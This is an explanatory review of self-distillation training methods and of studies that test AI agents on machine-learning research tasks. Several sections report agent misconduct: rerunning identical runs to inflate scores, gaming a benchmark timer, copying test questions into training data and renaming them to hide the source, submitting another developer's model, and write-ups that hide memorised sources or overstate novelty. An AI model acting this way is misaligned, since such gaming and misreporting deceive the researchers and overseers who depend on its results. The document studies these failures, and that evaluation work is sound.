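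Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, wanted a model to learn new skills without losing old ones. Their teacher's prompt contains an expert's demonstration. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right software tool in 42% of cases on its own and in 100% with the demonstration in its prompt, so the model could learn a lot from the teacher. After training on three skills in succession, the model kept all three, while a model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost each skill as it started learning the next.

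Shenfeld and colleagues describe the three papers as concurrent and independent. This overstates their independence, since Hübotter is one of their co-authors and Shenfeld joined the SDPO project in December 2025. The UCLA-led paper shares no authors with the other two. The evidence therefore supports two independent discoveries for language models, or three counting the grid-world paper.

Near-simultaneous discovery suggests that the parts had become common knowledge and that the next step was within reach, but any one researcher may still have been unlikely to find it. If a thousand teams each had a 0.3% chance of finding the answer in a given year, we would expect about three discoveries that year, and nearly every team would have missed it. Context distillation dates from 2022, on-policy distillation for language models from 2023 and GRPO from 2024, and GRPO's weakness on hard questions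 was known. The parts were available for over a year before anyone published the combination. SDPO, the target that Owen and Bye describe for their reinvention test, was therefore a step that good researchers could take in 2025 but most didn't.

### What later experiments found

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran SDPO and OPSD in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* and cast doubt on the main coding result. Hübotter and colleagues had held back half of each problem's tests during training, then evaluated the model on the same problems with all the tests. A model can do well on that evaluation by learning the solutions to those problems. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained on half the problems and tested on the other half, with 200 steps and four seeds. The table gives the change in accuracy on the unseen problems, in percentage points.

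| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

The original finding held up on the problems used for training. After 80 steps, about where Hübotter and colleagues had stopped, SDPO was ahead with all three models, though GRPO overtook it with both Qwen3 models after about 160 steps. The 48.8% and 41.2% are therefore sound measurements of how fast a model learns the problems it practises on, but they are not evidence that it has become a better programmer. GRPO trained on the same half of the 131 problems and improved on the unseen problems with every model. This counts against the objections that any method might memorise such a tiny training set and that a change of half a point on about 65 problems means nothing.

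Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's updates with the direction that would most increase reward on unseen problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. GRPO's updates scored between 0.07 and 0.42, while SDPO's scored −0.17, 0.01 and 0.06 on the three models in the table. SDPO's updates were also far less noisy than GRPO's, as expected from a method that gets so much more information per answer, but their consistent direction was of little use on new problems.

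The science and tool-use experiments did have separate test questions, and both methods produced real improvements on them. SDPO learned faster at first in three of the five subjects, but most of its lead disappeared with longer training. After 200 steps with Qwen3-8B, SDPO averaged 66.1% and GRPO 67.0%, up from 49.6%. SDPO was still clearly better in chemistry and clearly worse in tool use. Training on one science with SDPO also lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. Hübotter and colleagues had found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they measured it only after the coding run, where SDPO's learning rate was a tenth of that in the science runs. This may explain part of the disagreement.

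SDPO can make a model worse at mathematics. Hübotter and colleagues had seen its short answers as an advantage. They were about a third as long as GRPO's and lacked the repeated "Hmm" and "Wait" that the researchers regarded as filler. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that such words often mark the point where a model detects a possible error. They tested a reasoning model on 100 hard problems, with and without the solution in its prompt. Including the solution reduced the number of words expressing doubt from about 180 per answer to about 9, and made the answers a seventh as long.

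They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on answers written without help, and to 20.2% after training on answers written with the solution in view. The model had learned to write as confidently as if it had seen the solution. SDPO itself, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt, cut the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it slightly. Kim and colleagues attribute the gains in chemistry to the narrow range of its questions, for which a confident routine is enough. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports a similar split between models, in which the same privileged information harmed those trained to reason at length and helped those trained only to follow instructions.

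Privileged information can also leak into the answers. According to *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), models trained with OPSD began to mention a "reference solution" that was nowhere in their prompt. They did so more and more often as training went on, and their accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. *DemoPSD* (2026) traces this to a gap that no amount of training can close. If y* is the solution in the teacher's prompt, then

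I(yₜ; y* | sₜ) > 0

where I, the mutual information, is how much y* reveals about the next token beyond what the student can already tell from sₜ. The student can match the teacher on average but never exactly. Once it has learned what the question itself supports, the remaining pressure is to memorise which solution goes with which question. The `range` example has this flaw in miniature. Nothing in the question says to leave out n, so a student that learns to leave it out has learned a fact about this one exchange and nothing about programming.

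It is doubtful whether the solution in the teacher's prompt contributes anything to OPSD. Qwen3 models can answer with or without long written reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues used teachers in the reasoning mode. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer without such reasoning and varied what the teacher had. Before training, the model averaged 19.3% on three sets of competition problems.

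| Teacher | Teacher's prompt | Student's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode | Correct solution | 33.1% |
| Reasoning mode | Solution to a different problem | 33.2% |
| Reasoning mode | No solution | 44.6% |
| Direct mode | Correct solution | 19.5% |

The student evidently picked up the habit of reasoning at length. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found the same pattern across three sizes of Qwen3. It also found that a teacher with the solution in its prompt could solve hard problems and recover from a student's errors, but did not reliably recognise those errors. This bears on the premise that a model can find its own faults in hindsight.

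SDPO's gains must have another source, because Hübotter and colleagues switched the reasoning mode off throughout. In their coding runs, the content of the feedback mattered. After 60 steps, students reached 39.9% when their teachers had only error reports, 42.6% when the teachers had only correct answers from the same group, and 48.3% when the teachers had both. These figures too come from the problems the models had trained on.

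## Could models that had never seen self-distillation reinvent it?

Owen and Bye present early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can make the kind of discovery that Hübotter and colleagues made with SDPO. When the results came out in October 2026, leading AI companies openly said they were building automated AI researchers. Agents could already write research software, create training data and improve a fixed metric, but it was much less clear whether one could take a project from a first idea to a working method.

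### What the agents had to do

Epoch AI gave each agent some starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours, and asked it to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. The agent had to think of the ideas itself, write the code, run and interpret the experiments, and keep going until it succeeded or gave up. Any technique would have counted, not just SDPO, if it was new to the model and brought a gain comparable to the one in the SDPO paper.

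The budget would cover about forty configurations at the scale of the SDPO experiments. That is far too few for a blind search like the one that produced Lion, so an agent had to choose its experiments with some care.

Epoch AI tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in a sandbox with no internet access. Their training data did not include the SDPO paper, but it did include the earlier work on distillation that SDPO builds on, so the agents started with roughly the knowledge of a well-read researcher in 2025.

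### The share of the gain

The results take the form of a share of the gain, which is the agent's improvement over the baseline divided by the human method's improvement over the same baseline:

share = (a − b) / (h − b)

where a is the score of the agent's method, h the score of the human method and b the baseline. A share of 1, or 100%, means that the agent matched the human method, and a share of 0 means that it gained nothing. The share is negative if the agent made things worse and exceeds 1 if it beat the human method. Scores on MLRC-Bench, a set of seven tasks from machine-learning research competitions, can likewise be negative or above 1, as Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark notes. Some of them measure an agent's improvement relative to the top human solution.

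The table converts the three shares that Owen and Bye report for Sol and Fable 5 into points, which are easier to judge. It uses the result of the original coding experiment, where SDPO beat GRPO by 7.6 points on 131 problems. InnovationEval's own baseline may differ, so the table gives only an idea of scale.

| Share of the gain | Points above the baseline | Extra problems solved, of 131 |
|---|---|---|
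| 100% (SDPO) | 7.6 | 10 |
| 35% (Sol, generous reading) | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 15% (Sol, adjusted) | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2% (Fable 5) | 0.15 | 0.2 |

The share of the gain an agent captures depends heavily on the baseline. In the chemistry runs with Olmo, GRPO scored 56.7% at first and 67.7% after Hübotter and colleagues tuned it for the task, while SDPO scored 80.0%. If an agent's method had scored 70% and SDPO's score were held fixed, the agent would have captured 57% of the gain over the untuned baseline but only 19% of the gain over the tuned one. A strong baseline, which Epoch AI says it used, therefore gives lower percentages, but it also makes a given percentage harder to reach by tuning alone.

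The share also depends on how well the human method works in the chosen setting. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compares ten self-distillation methods with GRPO on four agent benchmarks and at three model sizes, and none of the ten beats GRPO everywhere. Where the human method's lead is close to zero, a trivial improvement by the agent would produce an enormous percentage. Where GRPO is ahead, as it was in biology, the formula gives no meaningful result. A reinvention test therefore has to use a setting in which the human method has a clear lead. This puts the agent at some disadvantage, because it has to match the human method where that method is known to do well and gets no credit for an idea that would have helped elsewhere.

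### What Sol and Fable 5 achieved

Of the two models, only Sol improved on the baseline, and its improvement was small. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye then excluded the improvement that came from outside the method, mostly from repeated runs (explained below), and adjusted for time because Sol's method made training significantly slower. These corrections reduced the share to 15%.

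The correction for time compares methods after equal training time instead of equal numbers of steps. Suppose the baseline completes 90 steps in six hours and reaches 41%. A new method reaches 43% after 90 steps, but each step takes twice as long, so after six hours it has completed only 45 steps and reached 41.5%. The correction therefore reduces its gain over the baseline from two points to half a point.

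Comparing methods at equal times is preferable because an agent can often gain some accuracy by using more computation on each step, for example by sampling sixteen answers per question instead of eight. Without a correction, that gain would count the same as one from a better idea. SDPO would lose little from the correction, since its steps take only slightly longer than GRPO's. But the first implementation of a new idea is often slow for reasons a competent engineer could fix later, so an equal-time comparison could lead to a worthwhile idea being rejected.

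That objection would be stronger if Sol had found a new idea. Owen and Bye think its improvement came from copying earlier methods it had access to. If so, even the 35% is optimisation-style progress, and a faster implementation would not change that. The share of the gain is calculated only from scores, so it can't show whether Sol copied. Somebody had to read Sol's work and compare it with existing methods to find that out.

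Fable 5's technique did not work, although the model reported an improvement. Owen and Bye put the technique's share at 2%, equivalent to a fifth of one programming problem in the original experiment.

These results concern a single human discovery, and Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

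### How repeated runs inflate a score

Both agents struggled to make progress and began repeating nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look like an improvement.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if the scores of identical runs follow a normal distribution. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a single run scores less than z standard deviations above the mean. The probability that all of n runs do so is Φ(z)ⁿ. For ten runs, the best score has an even chance of exceeding the value of z at which

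Φ(z)¹⁰ = 0.5

which gives Φ(z) ≈ 0.933 and z ≈ 1.50. The best score is on average slightly higher than this, at about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, because the best run is occasionally very lucky.

The next table uses an assumed standard deviation of one percentage point and compares the result with SDPO's original gap of 7.6 points. The method is exactly as good as the baseline in every row.

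| Identical runs | Average lead of the best run over the mean | Apparent share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 points | 11% |
| 10 | 1.54 points | 20% |
| 30 | 2.04 points | 27% |
| 100 | 2.51 points | 33% |

With this much noise, an agent could appear to achieve 15% of SDPO's gain by running the baseline ten times and reporting the best result. With the noise that Lambert reports for GPQA, about 1.5 points, the apparent share would be 30%. But going from ten runs to a hundred would add only one more point, and no practical number of reruns would produce the full gap of 7.6 points. An agent could therefore fake only a small share of SDPO's gain this way.

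The inflation comes from comparing a maximum with an average. If the baseline's score were also the best of ten runs, luck would raise both scores by roughly the same amount.

Owen and Bye quote Fable 5 describing its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. A run can produce several, so an agent that picks the best checkpoint from many runs has even more scores to choose from than the table allows for, although checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar. Luck can also raise a checkpoint's score in two ways. Training may have gone unusually well, so the saved model really is better, or the model may have scored above its true ability on that test. Testing the same checkpoint again can detect only the second kind of luck. To find out whether the method is any good, one has to train again from the start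 with new seeds.

This is straightforward when training takes little compute. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, an account of a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, reports scores based on 200 runs of each solution. Averaging that many runs reduces the noise to about a fourteenth of a single run's. At 24 GPU-hours a run, 200 runs would take 4,800 GPU-hours, well over an agent's entire budget in InnovationEval.

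Smaller numbers can still settle most questions. If the standard deviation is one point, and an agent runs the baseline and its own method three times each, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.8 points

A gain of 7.6 points would be clear at this level of noise, while a gain of 1.1 points could easily be chance. Ten runs of each would reduce the standard error to about 0.45 points and take 480 GPU-hours, roughly a sixth of the budget. Noise of this size would therefore not hide the benefit of a method as good as SDPO from an agent that had a working version, but it does make small gains hard to confirm, and the agents had only small gains.

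### What the agents knew and what they wrote

According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and went ahead anyway. This is evidence against the kind of innocent mistake that people who run experiments also make. Owen and Bye think it was probably reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. They do not claim to know how much of it was intentional cheating, since confusion or incoherence could produce some of the same behaviour.

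Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some metrics. Sol did not mention them.

Sol cheated in other tests, which makes confusion a less plausible explanation in its case. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. After METR discarded the attempts in which Sol had cheated, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. Its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider this robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

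Both agents also exaggerated the novelty of their work in InnovationEval. They described their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had started from it. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. The write-ups would still have misled readers, because the agents left out that their methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both.

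This makes the agents less useful as researchers than you would expect from their scores. If a person has to read the transcripts, trace each idea to its source and retrain the models to judge a result, the agent has saved much less labour than it appears to. A failed experiment that the agent reports honestly is at least easy to use, because nobody has to repeat it.

### When the answer was available

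Between the design of the test and the final write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their more recent training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. Testing them could therefore show only whether a model that already knows the idea can make it work, not whether a model can invent it. Owen and Bye expected the task to be easier for these models.

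Astra got the highest score of any model in the test, using a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up mentioned neither SDPO nor any other source. But Astra had searched the starting code for the string "SDPO", which an agent that had never heard of the method would have had no reason to do. Owen and Bye conclude that Astra's score came mostly from memory.

Without the transcript, a reader of the score and write-up might have mistaken Astra's method for the first successful reinvention. A model's knowledge cutoff is one safeguard against this mistake, but a record of what the agent searched for is also worth having.

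Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score.

Negative results are not surprising at this stage, since SDPO did worse than GRPO in the original coding experiment without anything to stabilize the teacher. Fable 5.1 may have had this problem or another one. But if it recalled the paper's results as well as its method, it had more reason than someone trying the idea for the first time to look for a fault in its implementation before rejecting the idea.

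Astra and Fable 5.1 both fell short of the original SDPO result. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that carrying out ideas, as well as coming up with them, is still a bottleneck for AI agents.

A model working from memory may have forgotten an important detail, so Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Owen and Bye expected this to help even more than having memorised some of the details. Sharing the paper also allowed a more direct comparison, because Fable 5 had already attempted the task without it. With the paper, Fable 5 no longer had to invent anything, but it still did not match the score that Hübotter and colleagues reported.

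## How far do agents get when they are given a score to improve?

Fable 5 captured 2% of SDPO's gain in InnovationEval. In August 2026 it came first among 18 on another research task, closing 82% of the gap between a tuned training recipe and the best human one. Agents are strongest on tasks like this second one, where they can raise their score a little at a time.

### The optimizer speedrun

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 agent runs on a variant of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Each run uses eight H200 data-centre GPUs. The agents train a language model with 124 million parameters, starting from a tuned baseline that needs 3,290 steps to reach the target error. They know only that a better method exists. The best human recipe needs 2,600 steps, according to a record claim that was still awaiting acceptance.

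| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours | Steps needed at the end | Share of the gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

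For Fable 5, the share of the gap is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 ≈ 82%

The 82% is the share of the human record's improvement over the baseline that Fable 5 achieved, not its performance as a percentage of the human level. The share of the gain in InnovationEval is the same kind of measure. Fable 5's recipe needs about 5% more steps than the human record, while the baseline needs about 27% more.

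Fable 5's true share may be a little higher, because Prime Intellect requires stronger statistical evidence than the contest, which accepted the same baseline at 3,250 steps. If the stricter rule also added forty steps to the human record, the share would be 87%. But in a related test that Prime Intellect cites, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. Such shares depend a good deal on which period of human progress they are measured against.

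The models' order in the table is also less certain than it appears. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after about 24 hours. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, so Fable 5's lead of 35 steps over Opus 5 could have been due to chance. Fable 5 then ran for three times as long as Opus 5, and half of its improvement came after the first day.

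### What the best runs changed

Most of the winning changes were to the optimizer. Some improved its preconditioning, which rescales the gradient so that the steepest directions do not dominate each step. Others set upper and lower limits on the size of the weights or their updates. The agents also kept the learning rate high for longer before lowering it, and averaged the model's parameters over the last part of training, which reduces noise.

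Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones. It had cut off internet access partly because agents in its earlier experiments seemed to focus too much on existing contest entries. Without internet access, the models were only slightly more creative.

Almost every model found the same ideas, but the best runs got more out of them by revisiting old decisions. After other parts of the recipe had changed, Opus 5 retuned β₂, the constant that controls how quickly the optimizer discounts past gradients, and set a new record. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a later addition had made them useless. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

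One of Kimi K3's experiments shows how an agent can use a cheap calculation to decide what to test. The Muon optimizer adjusts each update, which is a matrix, so that its singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) end up near 1. Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon applies a polynomial to the values several times:

p(x) = ax + bx³ + cx⁵

With the usual coefficients of 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, six rounds left the singular values between 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 wrote a numerical search for better coefficients and found 2.363, −2.168 and 0.806, which brought the values to within 0.1% of 1. When it trained the language model with each set, the new coefficients gave a slightly higher error than the usual ones, 3.28895 compared with 3.28684, and Kimi K3 revised its hypothesis.

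A difference of 0.002 is close to the random variation between runs. The rule for accepting a record requires the mean of eight runs to beat the target by 0.00141, a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for a single run and about 0.0018 for the difference between two runs with different seeds. One comparison could not prove that the new coefficients were harmful, but it gave Kimi K3 little reason to pursue them further.

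In 42 of about a hundred runs, the agents noticed that rerunning the same recipe on the same seed still changes the result slightly, because GPUs are not deterministic. Prime Intellect had deliberately not told them this. The variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can compare two recipes on the same seed and detect improvements that the differences between seeds would otherwise hide. Several models redesigned their experiments to do this.

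This is strong optimisation-style progress, but its practical value is uncertain. Unlike InnovationEval, the contest doesn't adjust for steps that take longer, so a winning optimizer may save no time. Prime Intellect itself is not strongly convinced that methods developed this way would scale, or that developers would use them in real training.

### Training an image classifier in under two seconds

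In a second speedrun, contestants try to train an image classifier as fast as possible on a single A100 GPU. The classifier must reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access. The agents started from the code that had set the record of 1.98 seconds.

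Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. Its main idea was progressive resizing, in which the network starts on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, moves to 28 by 28 after a few passes through the data, and finishes at the full 32 by 32. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the originals, so the early steps are much faster. The smaller images also contain less information, so training needs slightly more steps, but it still takes less time overall. Four of Fable 5's five attempts used some form of this idea. The best attempt also changed the network's pooling, which condenses the image as it passes through the layers, and reduced the overhead of running the code on the GPU.

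Progressive resizing is standard in speed contests on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but no public CIFAR-10 entry had used it. Applying a known technique to a new but similar setting would probably count as moderate on METR's scale of depth.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the 1.98-second code, so the evaluators gave them an older solution that takes 2.59 seconds. Both models then cut the measured time by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. The evaluators had lengthened that schedule to 10.5 passes through the data to make sure the starting code reached 94%, and every attempt by either model reduced it to between 9 and 9.75 passes. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from removing training that the evaluators had added. Fable 5's 7.6% improvement was harder to achieve because it started from the 1.98-second code, which the other two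 models could not beat.

Both older models had considered progressive resizing too, but neither tested it. In one attempt, Opus 4.8 listed it among possible speedups, then wrongly recalled that the fastest known solutions already did something similar.

### Seconds that came from the stopwatch

All three models also tried to reduce the measured time without making training faster, and Fable 5 did so most often and most ingeniously. Its measured improvement during the runs was 22.0%, but the real improvement was 7.6%. The evaluators got the real figure only after reading its best solution, removing the code that gamed the timer, and timing what was left.

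Fable 5 prepared all the randomly altered copies of the training images before the timer started. With that work uncounted, its best solution would have taken 1.77 seconds. It also kept resubmitting essentially the same program to try to get a faster machine, which could lower the time to 1.73 seconds. A third trick was to wait 60 seconds before each timed run so that the GPU could cool down. This saved about 9 milliseconds, compared with 150 for the legitimate changes.

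In many cases, Fable 5 turned to the tricks only after it had finished its legitimate work, reported that it was done, and received an automatic message to keep improving. In its notes, it used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm or the code that runs on the GPU, so it seems to have recognised a difference, even if it did not regard the rest as cheating. Its reports were also unreliable in other ways. After an attempt that found no real speedup, it listed parts of the code it had started with among its contributions.

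Prime Intellect also told its agents never to stop, yet its AI monitor audited every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports. The contest's rules probably explain much of the difference, because they closed off the easy ways to fake a score. The contest measured steps, which a faster machine does not reduce, and the agents could not change the seeds or the program that checks a record. Prime Intellect had tightened these rules after agents in earlier experiments exploited the statistical test.

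### Ten hours to post-train a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject of InnovationEval because its task is post-training. It gave each agent a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agent had internet access and could choose any method, but it received no starter code, training data or settings. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. For comparison, the study also tested the official versions of the same models, which their developers had post-trained.

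In one run, Opus 4.5 had to teach the base model Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The model scored zero at first. Opus 4.5 found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the command timed out with training only 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%. It then used its last 48 minutes for a run on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%.

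The best agent in the study, which used Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. It closed 36% of the gap between the base and official models. Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark by the inverse of that gap, so the 36% is also the simple average of the shares in the last column of the table. All the other figures are percentage scores, averaged over the four base models.

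| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | Best agent | Official model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
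| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |

These results are less impressive next to the third column, where putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt, with no training at all, raises its average to 18.1%. The agent's training was clearly better than this only on BFCL, where an answer must be a function call in exactly the right form, and was about as good or worse on the other six benchmarks. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, which a little supervised fine-tuning can correct. Epoch AI, which tracks the benchmark's public leaderboard, says the average score reflects broad post-training competence, but this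 agent's average is higher than the prompted base model's only because of BFCL.

Agents beat the official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's version. But the agent only had to train its model for one test, whereas Google had trained a general-purpose assistant.

All these scores come from models released by early 2026. Scores had risen quickly until then, from an average of just 9.9% for Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, which Rank and colleagues did not test, would probably do better.

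### What the agents chose to work on

Although the agents could use any training algorithm, all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and they always used GRPO after a first round of fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 did this in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Otherwise the agents worked on the data, the format of the examples and the training settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script for a task, nearly all variations on the same method.

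The agents' limited budget gave them good reason to be conservative. A PostTrainBench agent had ten GPU-hours for everything, while one of the main runs in the SDPO experiments took 24, albeit with larger models. Fine-tuning is also the obvious first remedy when a base model can't yet answer in the right format. The agents' conservative choices are therefore weak evidence that agents can't invent a training method, but because of them, gains on PostTrainBench are no evidence that agents can.

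Some agents took shortcuts here as well. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to inspect the code and data, and gave the base model's score to any run that broke the rules. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, also broke the rules most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. It copied test questions into its training data, and in one case it renamed the functions in them, apparently to hide where they came from. In one run, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model after its own training had failed repeatedly.

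### Fast feedback, a single number and a working start

The speedruns suit agents because an agent can test an idea quickly. A CIFAR-10 network trains in two seconds. In the optimizer speedrun, one agent's script allowed thirty minutes for each training run, and at that rate Fable 5 could have fit about four hundred runs into its 8.7 days. An InnovationEval budget would cover only about 125 runs the size of those in the SDPO experiments. In PostTrainBench, one badly planned run took more than half the available time.

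A single score matters because the agent can use it to decide which changes to keep. It only has to check whether the error falls by more than the noise, so nobody has to judge whether a change is interesting. With many runs that each take little compute, even an agent with mediocre judgement can find improvements by trying enough changes, and better agents can combine dozens of gains that are each too small to matter alone.

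An agent that starts with working code can always fall back on it. If a change to the optimizer fails, the agent restores the previous version and has lost only one run. In PostTrainBench, the agent has to build its own training pipeline before it can improve anything, and agents did noticeably worse there than the best agents did in the speedruns.

How far the two models tested on InnovationEval got depended heavily on the type of task. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap in the optimizer speedrun and captured 2% of SDPO's gain. For Sol, the figures were 36% and 15%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, partly because Prime Intellect continued only the best of several runs. More importantly, the human speedrun record combines many improvements, and an agent gets credit for each one it finds or replaces. SDPO depends on a single idea, and implementing half of it may bring no gain. The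 simplest version of SDPO did worse than GRPO, so an agent that keeps only the changes that raise its score would have discarded it.

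## How often are the methods that AI finds new?

A solution's score does not show whether its approach is new. In *Beyond Final Scores* (August 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues audited 252 solutions by AI agents and judged that three of them, or 1.2%, took a new approach.

### An audit of 252 solutions

The solutions came from seven models working on 36 tasks. Fifteen tasks involved speeding up software systems, ten were puzzles, seven involved developing models, and four required low-level GPU code. In every task, the agent started with a working but deliberately poor program and had two to twelve hours to improve it. Another program then scored the result against the starting version and an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times, and the audit covers the best attempt.

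Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 assign each solution to one of eight categories, based on the task description, the standard technique for that task, the agent's changes to the code and the agent's notes. The last row of the table combines five of these categories.

| Category | What earns it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | Several known techniques applied together | 111 (44.0%) |
| Exploiting the evaluation | Getting the score without doing the intended computation | 16 (6.3%) |
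| New approach | A core idea clearly outside the standard repertoire for the task | 3 (1.2%) |
| All others | Tuning, data and reward engineering, a single textbook algorithm, an answer found by search and written into the code, or unclassifiable | 122 (48.4%) |

A solution counted as new only if a competent practitioner would not recognise its core idea as a known technique. A very fast version of a textbook method did not count, and neither did a combination of a dozen known methods. Opus 4.8 had to put doubtful cases in one of the ordinary categories. Li and colleagues then reviewed by hand every solution it had labelled new, and kept the label only where the idea clearly went beyond established approaches.

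One of the three survivors is a logic circuit by GLM-5.2 that compares numbers without spare bits for intermediate results. It combines the Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits if a third bit is 1, with algebraic normal form, a standard way of writing logical functions. In another task, Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. It used optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image is moving, to warp the existing frame. Video compression has relied on much the same principle for decades, so at most its application to this task is new.

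The third case is from LongCat 2.0, a model made by Meituan, where most of the study's authors work. The task was to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored parameters. The standard technique uses gradients to rank the bits by how much damage each would do. LongCat found that a small set of bits in the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, acts as a chokepoint. Li and colleagues say that none of the three cases involved a new technical building block. They attribute the novelty to seeing the problem differently and using familiar parts accordingly, which Boden would call combining.

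LongCat's case is weak evidence of how well Opus 4.8 can spot novelty, because Opus 4.8's instructions almost described the solution. One of the examples they gave of a reframed problem was a bit-flip attack turned into a search for the one weight that makes the network fail. Opus 4.8 would more easily have missed a kind of novelty that Li and colleagues had not thought of.

The 1.2% is a rough figure. It rests on only three cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 3.4%. The audit also left out any new idea that scored worse than a standard one by the same model, which would have excluded the simplest version of SDPO. Only solutions labelled new got a second look, so nobody corrected any new approaches wrongly labelled as not new. Still, if Opus 4.8 had missed three new approaches for each one it found, the total would be 12, or less than 5%. There is no comparable figure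 for people. Human experts given the same tasks and the same few hours might also have combined known techniques most of the time, so the audit does not show that agents are less inventive than human experts.

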